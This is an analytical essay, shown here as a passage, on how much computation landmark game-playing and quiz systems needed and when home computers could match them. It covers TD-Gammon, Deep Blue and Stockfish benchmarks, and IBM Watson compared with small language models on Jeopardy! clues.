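Dropout randomly switches off some neurons during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Shifting the images has a similar purpose. By the second row, the network had learned its training images perfectly, and the remaining problem was getting it to do equally well on new ones.

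In this experiment, faster hardware helped by making modern methods and more data practical. Karpathy found that extra passes with the original methods gave no substantial improvement. The modern methods reduced the errors from 82 to 32, about 60 per cent, for 3.5 times as much training computation. More data with the old methods reduced the errors to 54. That run made 100 passes through 50,000 images and took 30 times as much computation as the original, which would have meant about three months of training on the 1989 workstation.

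The individual steps are less certain than the overall gain. On a test of this size, a rise from 82 errors to 87 could easily be chance. Karpathy also seems to have judged every change on the same test digits, which would make the later results look slightly too good. The fall from 82 errors to 32 is much too large for either problem to explain.

None of the changes increased the computation needed to read a digit. But by then Karpathy was running out of easy improvements, and he expected that any further large gain would need a bigger network, which would take more computation to train and run.

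### How TD-Gammon taught itself

Samuel's idea of correcting an earlier score with a later one reappeared in temporal-difference learning, a family of methods named by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Gerald Tesauro of IBM applied these methods to backgammon, a dice game in which two players race their pieces around a board.

Suppose a network gives White a 60 per cent chance of winning and, one move later, a 50 per cent chance. The second estimate is probably better because it takes one more move into account. The training program therefore adjusts the network's parameters to slightly lower its estimate for the first position. At the end of the game, the program uses the actual result in place of the next estimate. Over many games, the results affect the estimates for final positions first, and then those for earlier ones.

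Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, gives the rule for each move:

change in parameters at step t = α × (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1 to t

Yₜ is the estimate at step t, and α is a small number that limits the size of each correction. ∇Yₖ is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the estimate for position k. λ, which is between 0 and 1, determines how far back a correction reaches. At λ = 0 it affects only the latest position, and at λ = 1 it affects all earlier positions equally. At λ = 0.5, the position three moves back gets an eighth of the correction.

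The network played both sides. It scored every position it could reach with the current roll and chose the best one for the player whose turn it was. Because its parameters started out random, early games could last hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between people. After a few thousand games it had learned basic tactics, such as hitting exposed pieces and protecting its own.

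In one experiment, Tesauro gave the network only the number of pieces at each place on the board. After 200,000 games, a version with 40 neurons in its middle layer was about as good as his earlier program, Neurogammon. Neurogammon had learned from records of expert play and used features he designed by hand. Adding those features to the self-taught network produced TD-Gammon, which was much stronger than either. The last version he describes trained on about 1.5 million games.

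Tesauro reports steadily better results against leading players. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games in 1991, version 2.0 lost 7 over 38 games in 1992, and version 2.1 lost 1 point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. These samples are small for a game that depends on dice. An earlier program, BKG, won a short match against the reigning world champion in 1979, but Robertie later estimated that BKG would lose 0.3 to 0.4 points per game against players at that level.

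Better evidence comes from "rollouts", in which a computer plays the game out thousands of times from each candidate move, with different dice rolls. Rollouts supported some of TD-Gammon's unusual choices, and experts changed how they played several opening rolls as a result. Kit Woolsey, one of the top-ranked players, thought TD-Gammon judged complex positions far better than he did, though he still saw weaknesses in its technical endings.

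### Why strong backgammon programs reached home computers so quickly

Tesauro wrote in 1995 that most commercial backgammon programs still lost well over one point per game to world-class players. But that same year IBM used a version of TD-Gammon to help sell OS/2, its operating system for personal computers. JellyFish, a commercial program that also used a neural network, was available to PC owners by the mid-1990s. Individuals could therefore run a system of about TD-Gammon's class within roughly four years of its first matches.

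Backgammon suited a small network because looking far ahead is impractical. Two dice can produce 21 different rolls, each with about 20 legal moves, so every extra move of lookahead multiplies the number of positions by about 400. Tesauro gives a factor of 8 to 10 for checkers and 30 to 40 for chess. A backgammon program therefore has to look only a move or two ahead and judge the resulting positions well, which a small network could do. Its estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, but the errors were nearly the same for similar positions, so they largely cancelled out when the program compared two moves.

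A network with about 200 inputs and 40 middle neurons has roughly 8,000 connections. Scoring 20 possible moves takes about 320,000 FLOP, which a 486 could do in less than a tenth of a second. Version 2.0 also evaluated the opponent's replies. Doing that for every roll and every legal move would have taken the same PC about 20 to 35 seconds, but examining only the most promising moves could have saved most of that time.

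Training took far more computation than play. For the network trained on 200,000 games, just choosing the moves would have taken about 3.6 × 10¹² FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 1.8 × 10¹³ FLOP for TD-Gammon, which seems plausible for a stronger version that had more inputs and played more games. At 10 million useful operations per second, a good rate for a workstation of the time, Epoch's figure works out to about three weeks.

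IBM kept TD-Gammon's parameters secret, but others soon built their own backgammon networks. They knew the method worked, and self-play supplied all the training data they needed. In 1992 a network that Boyan had built as a student came second at the Computer Games Olympiad in London. Reproducing TD-Gammon itself was harder, and the programmer behind the blog zabkat complains that Tesauro published few of the details.

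A 486 running at full speed would have needed 30 to 52 days for the training computation, so it narrowly fails the one-month test. A 233 MHz Pentium II from 1997 could have finished in about 21 hours at full speed, or in under four days at a quarter of that speed.

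## Deep Blue, 1997

On 11 May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world chess champion in a match under tournament conditions, winning 3½–2½ against Garry Kasparov. Home computers matched its playing strength in about 2006, and a phone did so three years later. Home computers probably didn't examine as many chess positions per second until about 2025. They matched its strength much earlier because later programs needed to examine far fewer positions to play equally well.

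### How Deep Blue chose a move

Deep Blue chose its moves by the same kind of search as Samuel's checkers program, but looked much further ahead. An average chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a full search 12 plies deep (a ply is one move by one side) would have to score about 35¹² positions, or 3 × 10¹⁸.

A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning makes this depth feasible. Suppose the program has already found a decent move and is now considering one that would lose its queen to a particular reply. That reply is enough to reject the move, so the program can skip the other 34 replies. If it examines the best moves first, it has to consider every move at one level of the search but only one reply at the next. The number of positions then grows about sixfold per ply, roughly the square root of 35. In *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, Hsu (1999), who designed the chips, gives a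 similar rate of about a thousandfold for every four plies.

A program also makes bad mistakes if it stops searching in the middle of an exchange, because it may count a captured queen and miss the recapture. Deep Blue therefore searched past its normal depth, mostly following captures, until the position was quiet. This "quiescence search" typically multiplies the number of positions searched by two to four. In an early test on another program, it was as valuable as searching four plies deeper, which can take a thousand times as many positions.

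Deep Blue had 30 IBM RS/6000 processors and 480 custom chess chips, 16 for each processor. In a 12-ply search, one processor searched the first four plies, reaching about a thousand positions. All 30 processors then searched four plies further, reaching about a million. The chess chips did the last four plies and the quiescence search. Software on the processors controlled two thirds of the depth but handled less than 1 per cent of the positions. The software also extended the search to about 40 plies along "forcing" lines, in which one side has few sensible replies.

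### What the chess chips did

Each chip contained a grid of 64 circuits, one for each square of the board. If a square held a piece, its circuit sent signals along the lines on which that piece could attack, so all possible captures appeared at once. Other circuits then picked the most valuable piece under attack and the least valuable piece that could take it. An ordinary program would waste time working out every move when it needed only one, but the chip worked them all out in parallel, which took no extra time.

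The chips scored positions in two stages. A rough score took one clock cycle. A full score, which covered features such as the king's safety and the arrangement of the pawns, took 11 cycles, but only about 15 per cent of positions needed it at realistic search depths. With everything included, each position took about 10 cycles on average. The chips ran at 20 to 25 million cycles per second, so each could examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

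At that rate, 480 chips could examine about a billion positions per second, but Hsu puts the sustained speed at 200 million. Deep Blue's designers later reported an average of 126 million for the longer searches in the 1997 match. Hsu says more work on the software could have made the system two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on chess knowledge instead. An earlier version was level with Kasparov after four games in 1996, but he then found its weaknesses and won the last two.

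Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second, or 36 billion in the three minutes it had for each move. It needed little training in the modern sense, because the team could adjust the weights in its scoring formula by hand and did so between games. The important question is therefore when individuals could run an equally good program.

### Why the LINPACK score is misleading

The most widely quoted figure for Deep Blue's speed is 11.38 billion FLOP per second. It comes from LINPACK, a test in which a computer solves a large set of linear equations using 64-bit numbers. TOP500's ranking of the world's fastest computers lists the result in its entry *SP P2SC 120 MHz*. The largest problem in the entry has 19,500 equations and takes about 5 trillion FLOP to solve, or seven minutes at Deep Blue's speed. The score ranked the machine 259th in the world in June 1997 and 388th five months later.

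The LINPACK score covers only the general-purpose processors, of which the ranking lists 32, two more than Hsu reports. The chess chips could not have contributed to it because they had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page on the company's history, gives the score and the 200 million positions per second in the same sentence. Dividing the score by that speed suggests 57 FLOP per position, but this figure leaves out the chess chips' work.

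To include them, we need to ask how many instructions an ordinary computer would have needed to do the same work. Hsu estimates up to 40,000 for each position:

200 million positions per second × 40,000 instructions = 8 × 10¹² instructions per second, or 8 million MIPS

At the peak rate of a billion positions per second, this would be 40 million MIPS. In *Robot*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) gives a lower figure for the chips, 3 million MIPS, or 15,000 instructions per position at the sustained rate. Hsu's figure of 40,000 is a maximum, so the two estimates are compatible.

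Moravec estimates Deep Blue's general-purpose computing power at 1,000 MIPS. That looks low, because its 30 processors ran at 120 MHz and could reach several thousand MIPS. Even at the higher figure, the chess chips provided at least several hundred times as much computation as the processors.

Both conversions estimate the computation needed to imitate the chips exactly. Programs turned out to need much less to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

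### When home computers caught up

| Measure | Deep Blue | Home computer | When matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINPACK speed | 11.38 billion FLOP per second | about 14 billion with a Core 2 Duo processor | 2006 |
| Positions per second | 126 to 200 million | 78 million in 2021 | about 2023 to 2025, if the trend continued |
| Equivalent instructions | 3 to 8 million MIPS | at most about 0.4 million MIPS in 2021 | not by 2026 on an ordinary desktop processor |
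| Strength | beat Kasparov 3½–2½ | Deep Fritz beat Vladimir Kramnik 4–2 | 2006 |

A home PC with a 233 MHz Pentium II could do at most 0.23 billion FLOP per second in 1997, about a fiftieth of Deep Blue's LINPACK score. Intel's Core 2 Duo processors went on sale in 2006, and a 2.4 GHz model had two cores that could each do four 64-bit operations per cycle, for a peak of 19.2 billion FLOP per second. Deep Blue's processors reached 74 per cent of their own peak on LINPACK, and at the same percentage the Core 2 Duo would score about 14 billion. The fastest single-core Pentium 4 peaked at less than 8 billion, below Deep Blue's score, so 2006 is a reasonable date for when a home PC could match Deep Blue.

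Deep Blue's lead was much larger in positions per second. Hsu tested a single chess chip that a hardware bug had slowed to between 7 and 14 per cent of its normal speed, and found it about as fast as the quickest commercial program on a 180 MHz Pentium Pro. This implies that the PC searched 140,000 to 350,000 positions per second. *So IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov*, a 1997 article in BYTE magazine, gives only 15,000 to 20,000 positions per second for Chessmaster 5000, another leading program. Deep Blue was roughly 600 to 13,000 times as fast as a PC, depending on the program.

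Programs differ so much because some spend more time judging each position. Hsu's slowed-down chip won all ten games against two of the top PC programs, although it searched no faster than they did. After further games, 40 in all, the chess chips had scored 95 per cent. Hsu cautions that these results exaggerate the difference in real strength, because his chips repeatedly exploited serious weaknesses in the commercial programs.

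Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, gives speeds for Stockfish, a free program that has been among the strongest for over a decade. Stockfish examined 10 million positions per second on a good Intel desktop processor from 2013 and 78 million on an AMD Ryzen 9 5950X from 2021, doubling every 2.7 years. At that pace, desktops would have reached Deep Blue's average for the match in about 2023 and its 200 million in about 2025. The true dates may be later, since AMD's best mainstream desktop processor still had 16 cores in 2025, as in 2021.

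Desktop processors are even further behind in equivalent instructions. The 5950X could execute at most about 0.4 million MIPS, so Stockfish used no more than about 5,000 instructions per position. Hsu's figure for imitating a chess chip was 40,000. A home computer can therefore match Deep Blue in positions per second long before it could run an exact imitation of the chips at full speed.

### From Deep Fritz to a phone

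Chess players measure strength in Elo points. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76 per cent against them. Hsu puts Kasparov at about 2815 in 1997 and Deep Blue's performance against him at about 2875, though he warns that six games are too few to take that number seriously.

PC programs could already beat top players in fast games. Hsu mentions one that beat Viswanathan Anand, then ranked second in the world, 4½–1½ in blitz and shortened games, but lost to him 1½–½ in slower ones. (Hsu's article dates the match to 1988, apparently a misprint for 1998.) In 2002 Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Kramnik, but it ran on an eight-processor server that few people could have afforded.

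Kramnik, then world champion, played Deep Fritz again in late 2006 and lost 4–2. The program ran on a PC with two dual-core processors and examined about 8 million positions per second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. Kramnik lost one of his two lost games by overlooking a checkmate in one move, so the score may overstate the program's strength. The PC was expensive, but a single four-core processor was cheap by the end of 2007.

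In 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on an HTC smartphone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with 9½ points out of 10 while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second.

| System | Year | Positions per second | Performance | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | about 2875 | 6 |
| Deep Fritz | 2006 | 8 million | about 2870 | 6 |
| Pocket Fritz 4 | 2009 | under 20,000 | 2898 | 10 |

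The performance ratings are nearly the same, while the search speed fell by a factor of 10,000. All three ratings are imprecise. Pocket Fritz 4's is the least certain because its opponents were much weaker than Kasparov or Kramnik, and a near-perfect score can't show how much stronger it was than those opponents. But an error of 100 or 200 points would matter little given such a large drop in speed.

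In 1999, Hsu was starting a company to make a chess chip for consumers. He thought the chip might let a desktop computer beat the world champion in a formal match as early as 2000. Deep Fritz did this in 2006 without a special chip.

Human players have since fallen far behind. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) lists Stockfish 13 at 3547 in July 2021, 665 points above the highest human rating, Magnus Carlsen's 2882 in 2014. A gap that size means Carlsen at his best would score about one point in 47 games against Stockfish 13. The comparison is rough, because programs now get their ratings almost entirely from games against other programs. Stockfish 17.1, released in March 2025, is free and stronger still. By 2026, an ordinary phone was more than powerful enough to run a program that no human could beat.

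### A modern program on a 1994 computer

In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) tried to find out whether a home computer in the 1990s could have matched Deep Blue with a better program. "Hardware overhang" means that computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs aren't yet good enough.

He used Stockfish 8, a 2016 version without a neural network. He limited the number of positions it could examine in each game instead of running it on old computers. He simulated 10,000 matches among the full program, slower versions of it, and older programs used as reference points. He then used old benchmark results to convert search speeds into MIPS, and MIPS into approximate years.

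At the speed of a 2019 computer, Stockfish 8 had a rating of about 3400. At 68 MIPS, its rating fell to 2850, which Hippke takes as Kasparov's level. A 100 MHz 486 processor, introduced in 1994, manages about 70 MIPS. The more common 66 MHz 486 was about a third slower and would have fallen a little short. Moravec estimated Deep Blue's computing power at 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times what Stockfish 8 needed to play at Kasparov's level.

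Hippke puts the error in his speed figures at perhaps 20 per cent, and certainly less than 50, and in his dates at up to two years. The real error may be larger, because some of his numbers conflict by a factor of ten or more. He writes that Stockfish 8 drops below 3000 at a few thousand MIPS, but also that it reaches about 3000 with half the computation of a 200 MHz Pentium, which would be 200 MIPS at most. Even if Stockfish 8 needed ten times the 68 MIPS to reach Kasparov's level, a 233 MHz Pentium II could have provided it, so a home computer with the right program could have played at Deep Blue's level in the year of the match.

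Hippke also kept memory constant, which he admits may be unrealistic for very old machines. Stockfish stores positions it has already searched so that it doesn't have to search them again. Its table of stored positions takes 128 megabytes by default, while a typical home computer of 1994 had 8 megabytes of memory. Hippke's 2021 post cites tests in which changing the size of the table made a difference of only a few Elo points. A slow computer also has fewer positions to store. At 5,000 positions per second, it would examine fewer than a million in three minutes, which would take up roughly 9 megabytes at about 10 bytes each. A smaller table would probably have weakened Stockfish somewhat, but not enough to change the date by much.

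The rating is less certain. Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate differences in strength, so the slowed-down Stockfish may have been better than 2850. But a program rated 2850 against other programs may not play at that level against people. Pocket Fritz 4's success at fewer than 20,000 positions per second makes Hippke's result more believable, but nobody has tested the slowed-down Stockfish against a player of Kasparov's strength.

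Running Stockfish 8 on a 1994 computer is different from being able to write it in 1994. Its developers decided which changes to keep by playing huge numbers of test games on volunteers' computers, and a programmer with a 486 could not have run that many games. The experiment shows that the hardware was fast enough, which makes 1994 the earliest possible date for matching Deep Blue. Somebody demonstrated it in 2006.

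The result applies less well to programs that rely on neural networks. Hippke also tested Leela Chess Zero, which follows the approach of DeepMind's AlphaZero. Leela needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish 8 to reach 3000 on an old processor, and larger networks might not run on such machines.

### An older program on a modern computer

The opposite experiment, running an old program on new hardware, proved harder. In his 2021 post, Hippke first tried Rebel 6.0, a leading program of the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish. Their ratings differed by 1,129 points on the hardware listed for each, so he expected only one draw in about 2,200 games. Because Rebel never won or drew, he could not tell how much the faster hardware had helped it.

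He therefore compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much computation (uncertainty range 30 to 35) to play equally well. Over those eight years, a good desktop processor costing less than $1,000 became about 8 times as fast. An eightfold increase in computation gave Stockfish 3 another 189 Elo points.

Hippke calculated hardware's share of the progress by dividing the 189 points by the difference between the two versions. That difference was 379 points on a rating list covering many programs and 631 points in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions of Stockfish play one another. He concluded that hardware explained 30 to 50 per cent of the progress in computer chess and that better software explained the rest.

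His division understates the role of software. Both differences are between the old and new versions on equal hardware, so they are entirely due to software. Adding the gain from a faster computer brings the total to 189 + 379 = 568 points, of which hardware provided a third. The split is similar when measured in doublings. Hardware provided three (a factor of 8) and software the equivalent of five (a factor of 32), so hardware's share was three out of eight, or 38 per cent.

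Using 631 points instead of 379 would reduce hardware's share to 23 per cent, but 631 doesn't fit the other results. Stockfish 3 gained about 63 points per doubling, so the five doublings it needed to catch up would be worth about 315 points, much closer to 379 than to 631.

These numbers come from games of 30 seconds or less. Hippke expected longer games to give similar results but didn't test them. The example command in his post names Stockfish 14 instead of 13, which leaves some doubt about the version he used. He also simulated faster hardware by allowing more time, but much of the gain between 2013 and 2021 came from additional cores. Cores searching in parallel duplicate some of one another's work, so the newer processor was probably worth somewhat less than eight times the thinking time.

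### How much of the progress came from hardware

Thompson and his co-authors reached a very different conclusion. Thompson and colleagues collected data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and measured computing power in positions per second. Over that period, ratings rose by 37.6 points a year on average. A regression on 31 programs gave:

Elo ≈ 1,078 + 242 × log₁₀(positions per second)

A tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of 242 rating points. Speed accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. The study attributes the remaining 12 per cent to other factors, such as better algorithms.

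Software improved over the same decades as hardware, so the 88 per cent doesn't measure how much of the progress hardware caused. Suppose every new program ran ten times as fast as the last and also had better software, and that each improvement added 100 points. Ratings would rise by exactly 200 points with each tenfold increase in speed. The regression would then attribute all 200 points and 100 per cent of the variation to speed, although speed contributed only half the gain. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this in their conclusion, saying that computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

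Because hardware speed and results both improve over time, they also compared changes from one program to the next instead of overall levels. In this comparison, a tenfold increase in speed was associated with a gain of only 93 points in chess, and changes in speed explained 3 per cent of the variation. This doesn't show that speed was unimportant. They point out that the comparison only detects immediate gains from faster hardware, and programmers may need time to take advantage of it.

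The formula leaves out a lot, as its predictions for particular systems show. It predicts ratings of about 3090 for Deep Blue, 2750 for Deep Fritz and less than 2120 for Pocket Fritz 4. The last figure is nearly 800 points below the phone's performance in Buenos Aires, a gap more than four times the regression's typical error of 180 points.

Hippke's experiment is better evidence of the effect of speed alone, because it gave the same program more time. His 63 points per doubling equals 209 points per tenfold increase, not far from the regression's 242. IBM's team had used a similar figure, 200 points, when planning the hardware for Deep Blue. The two studies therefore give roughly similar estimates of the benefit of a faster computer and differ mainly in the share of total progress they attribute to it.

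Much of that disagreement comes from the different periods they cover. Thompson and colleagues found that the computing power used by chess programs grew by a factor of about 10⁸ between 1957 and 2019. At 209 points per tenfold increase, that growth would account for about 1,670 of the roughly 2,300 points gained over those 62 years, or about 70 per cent. Between 2013 and 2021, hardware provided only about a third of Stockfish's gain.

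The 70 per cent is a rough figure, since the benefit of speed isn't constant. In tests with another program, Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions per move added about 300 points, but doubling it from 2 million to 4 million added only about 80. Early programs therefore probably gained more from faster computers than recent ones did. Thompson and colleagues also found that the cost of the computers used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. Builders of the strongest programs mostly stopped buying larger machines, and software improvements accounted for more of the progress.

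For Go, the same study found almost the same benefit, 246 Elo points for a tenfold increase in FLOP per second, but computing power explained only 49 per cent of the variation across 104 programs. The ratings were less exact because the researchers had to convert them from players' ranks and handicaps. Methods also improved greatly in 2006, when programs began using Monte Carlo tree search, which originally judged a position by playing many random games from it. When the researchers compared changes between successive Go programs, a tenfold increase in computing power was still associated with a gain of 209 points, and computing power explained 24 per cent of the variation. The link between computing power and strength therefore held up better for Go than for chess, even though computing power explained less of the overall variation in Go.

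## IBM Watson on Jeopardy!, 2011

In 2011 IBM's Watson won a match on the American quiz show Jeopardy! against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the show's most successful contestants. By 2024 a person with one graphics card could run a language model, which works very differently from Watson, and answer the show's clues about as accurately. Even in 2026, no home computer could run Watson itself at the speed of the match.

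A Jeopardy! clue is a statement, such as "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and contestants name the person or thing it describes. After the host finishes reading the clue, the first of the three contestants to buzz in may answer. A right answer earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses the same amount, so contestants must judge within seconds whether they know the answer.

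### How Watson answered a clue

Watson had no internet connection during play. It searched a stored collection of about 200 million pages, including encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes how Watson processed each clue.

Watson first analysed the clue's grammar and looked for a word that showed what type of answer to find, such as "maneuver" in a clue about castling in chess. IBM's researchers found 2,500 different words of this type in a sample of 20,000 clues, and 12 per cent of the clues had none. Because the clues varied so much, Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of them.

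For the rest, Watson ran several kinds of text search and collected several hundred candidate answers, such as page titles and names, from the results. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of clues. Later steps could not recover an answer that the search had missed. Quick checks then reduced the list to about 100.

Watson next searched for evidence on each remaining candidate by adding the candidate's name to the words of the clue. More than 50 scoring programs rated the evidence. For the clue about the pardon, one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A program that counted shared words gave Ford and Nixon nearly the same score, but one that compared grammatical structure scored Nixon higher, because the answer had to be the person who was pardoned. Other programs checked dates and places. A date check ruled out Thoreau, a leading candidate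 for a clue about a tax collector in 1594, because he was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson merged different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". A statistical model trained on old clues then used the scores to rank the answers and estimate the probability that the top one was right. Watson pressed the buzzer if this probability was high enough. The threshold could change near the end of a game, because a player far behind may have to gamble on the last clue.

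### How good Watson was

In IBM's tests on clues Watson had not seen before, by 2010 it attempted 70 per cent of the clues and got about 85 per cent of those right. When it had to answer every clue, its accuracy was probably about 70 per cent, since Ferrucci and colleagues describe a score of 67 per cent on another set of questions as nearly level with its Jeopardy! result. An older IBM system, adapted to the show in four weeks, had scored 13 per cent.

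The best human players probably knew more answers than Watson. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimated from past games that the ten most successful contestants tried to answer 85.5 per cent of ordinary clues and were right on 91.5 per cent of those, or 78 per cent of the total. But it also estimated that Watson would win about 70 per cent of contested buzzes against two such players. Watson won 71 per cent of its 55 practice games against strong former champions.

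The deciding round of the match took place on 14 January 2011, a month before it aired, according to the project's leader, Ferrucci (2013). The match had only two games, and luck with large bets can decide a game, so IBM's tests on thousands of clues better measure how well Watson answered.

### Watson's hardware and a home computer

Watson ran on 90 servers with 32 processor cores each, or 2,880 cores in total. The IBM white paper *Watson* (2011) gives the system's memory as 16 terabytes and its speed as more than 80 trillion FLOP per second. Dow (2011), an IBM engineer, said in the talk *A Hardware & Software Overview* that the servers would have cost about $3 million. That is more than $4 million in today's money.

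| Measure | Watson | Individual's hardware | When matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated peak speed | about 82 trillion FLOP per second | 82.6 trillion (RTX 4090, 32-bit) | 2022 |
| The same speed in 64-bit arithmetic | about 82 trillion FLOP per second | 1.6 trillion (RTX 5090) | not by 2026 |
| Memory | 16 terabytes | 0.128 terabytes (DGX Spark) | not by 2026 |
| Time per clue with Watson's programs | about 3 seconds | 2 to 8 minutes on 16 cores, if memory allowed | not by 2026 |
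| Share of clues right when answering all | about 70 per cent | 67 to 74 per cent (language models) | 2024 |

IBM doesn't say which number format its speed refers to, but the figure can be reconstructed. Each core ran at 3.55 billion cycles per second and could do eight 64-bit operations per cycle:

2,880 × (3.55 × 10⁹) × 8 ≈ 8.2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second

IBM's figure is therefore almost certainly a theoretical peak for 64-bit arithmetic. The RTX 4090 narrowly passed it in October 2022, but only in 32-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's recent gaming cards do 64-bit arithmetic at a sixty-fourth of their 32-bit speed, so even the RTX 5090's 64-bit peak is only a fiftieth of Watson's.

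No computer within an individual's budget comes close to Watson's 16 terabytes of memory. A well-equipped desktop had 8 gigabytes in 2011, Dow says. But Watson's text took up only about 1 terabyte, and IBM kept it in memory because rotating disks were too slow to search. A modern solid-state drive can hold that much text and retrieve it far faster, so a home version might need much less memory. This would be hard to test, though, because IBM didn't publish Watson's programs.

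### Why the peak speed says little

An early version of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single 2.6 GHz core (IBM Research, 2010). Divided evenly among 2,880 cores, the same work would take 2.5 seconds, close to the 3 to 5 seconds that Ferrucci and colleagues report for a cluster of more than 2,500 cores. Spreading the work over thousands of cores wasted little time because the work consisted of many independent jobs. One core could look for evidence about Nixon while another did the same for Ford.

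Like chess programs, however, these jobs were a poor fit for a graphics card. They analysed sentences, searched indexes and compared text, taking different paths depending on what they found. Much of the work involved no floating-point arithmetic. Watson's developers wrote most of the new software in Java and C++ for ordinary processors. Moving it to a graphics card would have meant rewriting hundreds of components, many of which would probably have gained little speed.

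A general-purpose processor gives a fairer comparison. IBM's test took two hours per clue on one core, so 16 such cores would need seven and a half minutes. A good desktop processor of 2025 has 16 cores, and if each is three or four times as fast as IBM's, it would need about two minutes. That is still around 40 times too slow for the show, even if the computer had enough memory.

### Language models on Jeopardy! clues

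O'Leary's *An analysis of Watson vs. BARD vs. ChatGPT* (2023) tested two chatbots on clues from the Watson match. Both were about as accurate as Watson on the clues where Watson's confidence had been high. The chatbots ran in their owners' data centres, so the result doesn't show what a home computer could do.

In a more useful test, published in August 2026 as *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee gave 529,939 Jeopardy! clues from 41 seasons to Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model that Alibaba released in September 2024. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, the model takes up 9 gigabytes, small enough for many gaming graphics cards. It answered from what it had learned in training, without searching any text, and got 67.0 per cent right. It typically took 0.83 seconds per clue while handling up to 32 at a time.

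The model may have seen many of these clues in its training data. Noever and McKee therefore looked separately at 8,950 clues that aired after that data ended, and the model still got 65 per cent right. Some new clues may closely resemble old ones, but the small drop in accuracy makes it unlikely that the model relied mainly on memorised answers.

They also claim that Watson would score zero on clues written after it was built. They didn't test this claim, which is hard to reconcile with IBM's results on unseen clues. Watson's text collection was fixed, so Watson couldn't know about later events, but most new clues ask about older facts.

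On a smaller, balanced sample of 1,384 clues, with more lenient marking, Qwen2.5-14B scored 71.5 per cent and the larger Qwen2.5-32B scored 73.9. Noever and McKee compare these results with 75.4 per cent for Watson, a figure they take from O'Leary's study of the match. A full two-game match has 122 clues, so 75.4 per cent would be 92 right answers, and chance alone could shift such a result by seven or eight percentage points either way. The roughly 70 per cent from IBM's larger tests is a better benchmark, and the two Qwen models come close to or slightly exceed it.

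Other home-sized models appear to be better at trivia. *Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report on an open language model, includes a Jeopardy! test on which Qwen2.5-32B scores 74.0. Google's Gemma 2 27B (June 2024) scores 80.7 on the same test, and Gemma 3 27B (2025) scores 82.1. At 4 bits per parameter, either Gemma model fits on a 24 GB card. These scores can be compared with one another, but the test differs from both Watson's and Noever and McKee's. Together, the results suggest that individuals could match Watson's accuracy on the clues by 2024. An earlier home model may also have matched it.

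### What the tests leave out

Winning Jeopardy! depends on buzzing and betting as well as answering accurately, and no published test appears to have pitted a language model on home hardware against champions under the rules of the televised match. The clues also differ, because IBM and the show's producers left out those that used pictures or sound or needed spoken instructions from the host. Noever and McKee scored every clue in their collection and don't mention removing such clues. Leaving them in could make the model look somewhat worse.

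Two parts of the show allow a fairer comparison with people because contestants can't decline to answer. The player who finds a hidden "Daily Double" must answer it alone, and every eligible player must answer the "Final Jeopardy" clue at the end. Tesauro and colleagues collected results for three groups of contestants.

| Player | Right on Daily Doubles | Right on Final Jeopardy |
|---|---|---|
| Average contestants | 64% | 50% |
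| 100 most successful contestants | 75% | 60% |
| Ten most successful contestants | 80.5% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67% | 48% |

On these clues, the 9-gigabyte model performs like an average contestant. Strict marking probably lowers its score by 3 to 5 points, and people have an advantage because they often choose categories they know before they find a Daily Double. The model did worst on Final Jeopardy and on wordplay, where it got 58 per cent right, compared with 88 per cent on science.

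A contestant also has to know when not to answer. A model that knows 67 per cent of the answers and attempts 70 per cent of the clues would be right on 96 per cent of its attempts if its confidence estimates were perfect, and on 67 per cent if they were unrelated to whether its answers were correct. Watson was right on about 85 per cent of its attempts. Noever and McKee didn't measure where Qwen2.5-14B falls in this range.

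Deciding when to answer remains difficult for newer systems. *Task-Specific Multimodal Question Answering Agents via Confidence Calibration and Incremental Reasoning* (2026) describes the top-scoring entry in a quiz contest where each question appears gradually and the program must choose when to buzz. The entry was right on 72.5 per cent of its buzzes, although it used models running in data centres. This figure isn't directly comparable with Watson's because the questions and rules differed.

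### More computation in training, less in answering

Watson did most of its work after it received a clue. Two hours on a 2.6 GHz core is about 1.9 × 10¹³ clock cycles. If the clue, the instructions and the answer take up 100 tokens in all, Qwen2.5-14B needs about 3 × 10¹² FLOP:

2 × (14.7 × 10⁹ parameters) × 100 tokens ≈ 3 × 10¹² FLOP

Cycles and FLOP can't be compared directly, but the language model's computation suits a graphics card far better than Watson's did. The reference card could do the arithmetic for a clue in about 0.04 seconds, though reading the parameters from memory would add time.

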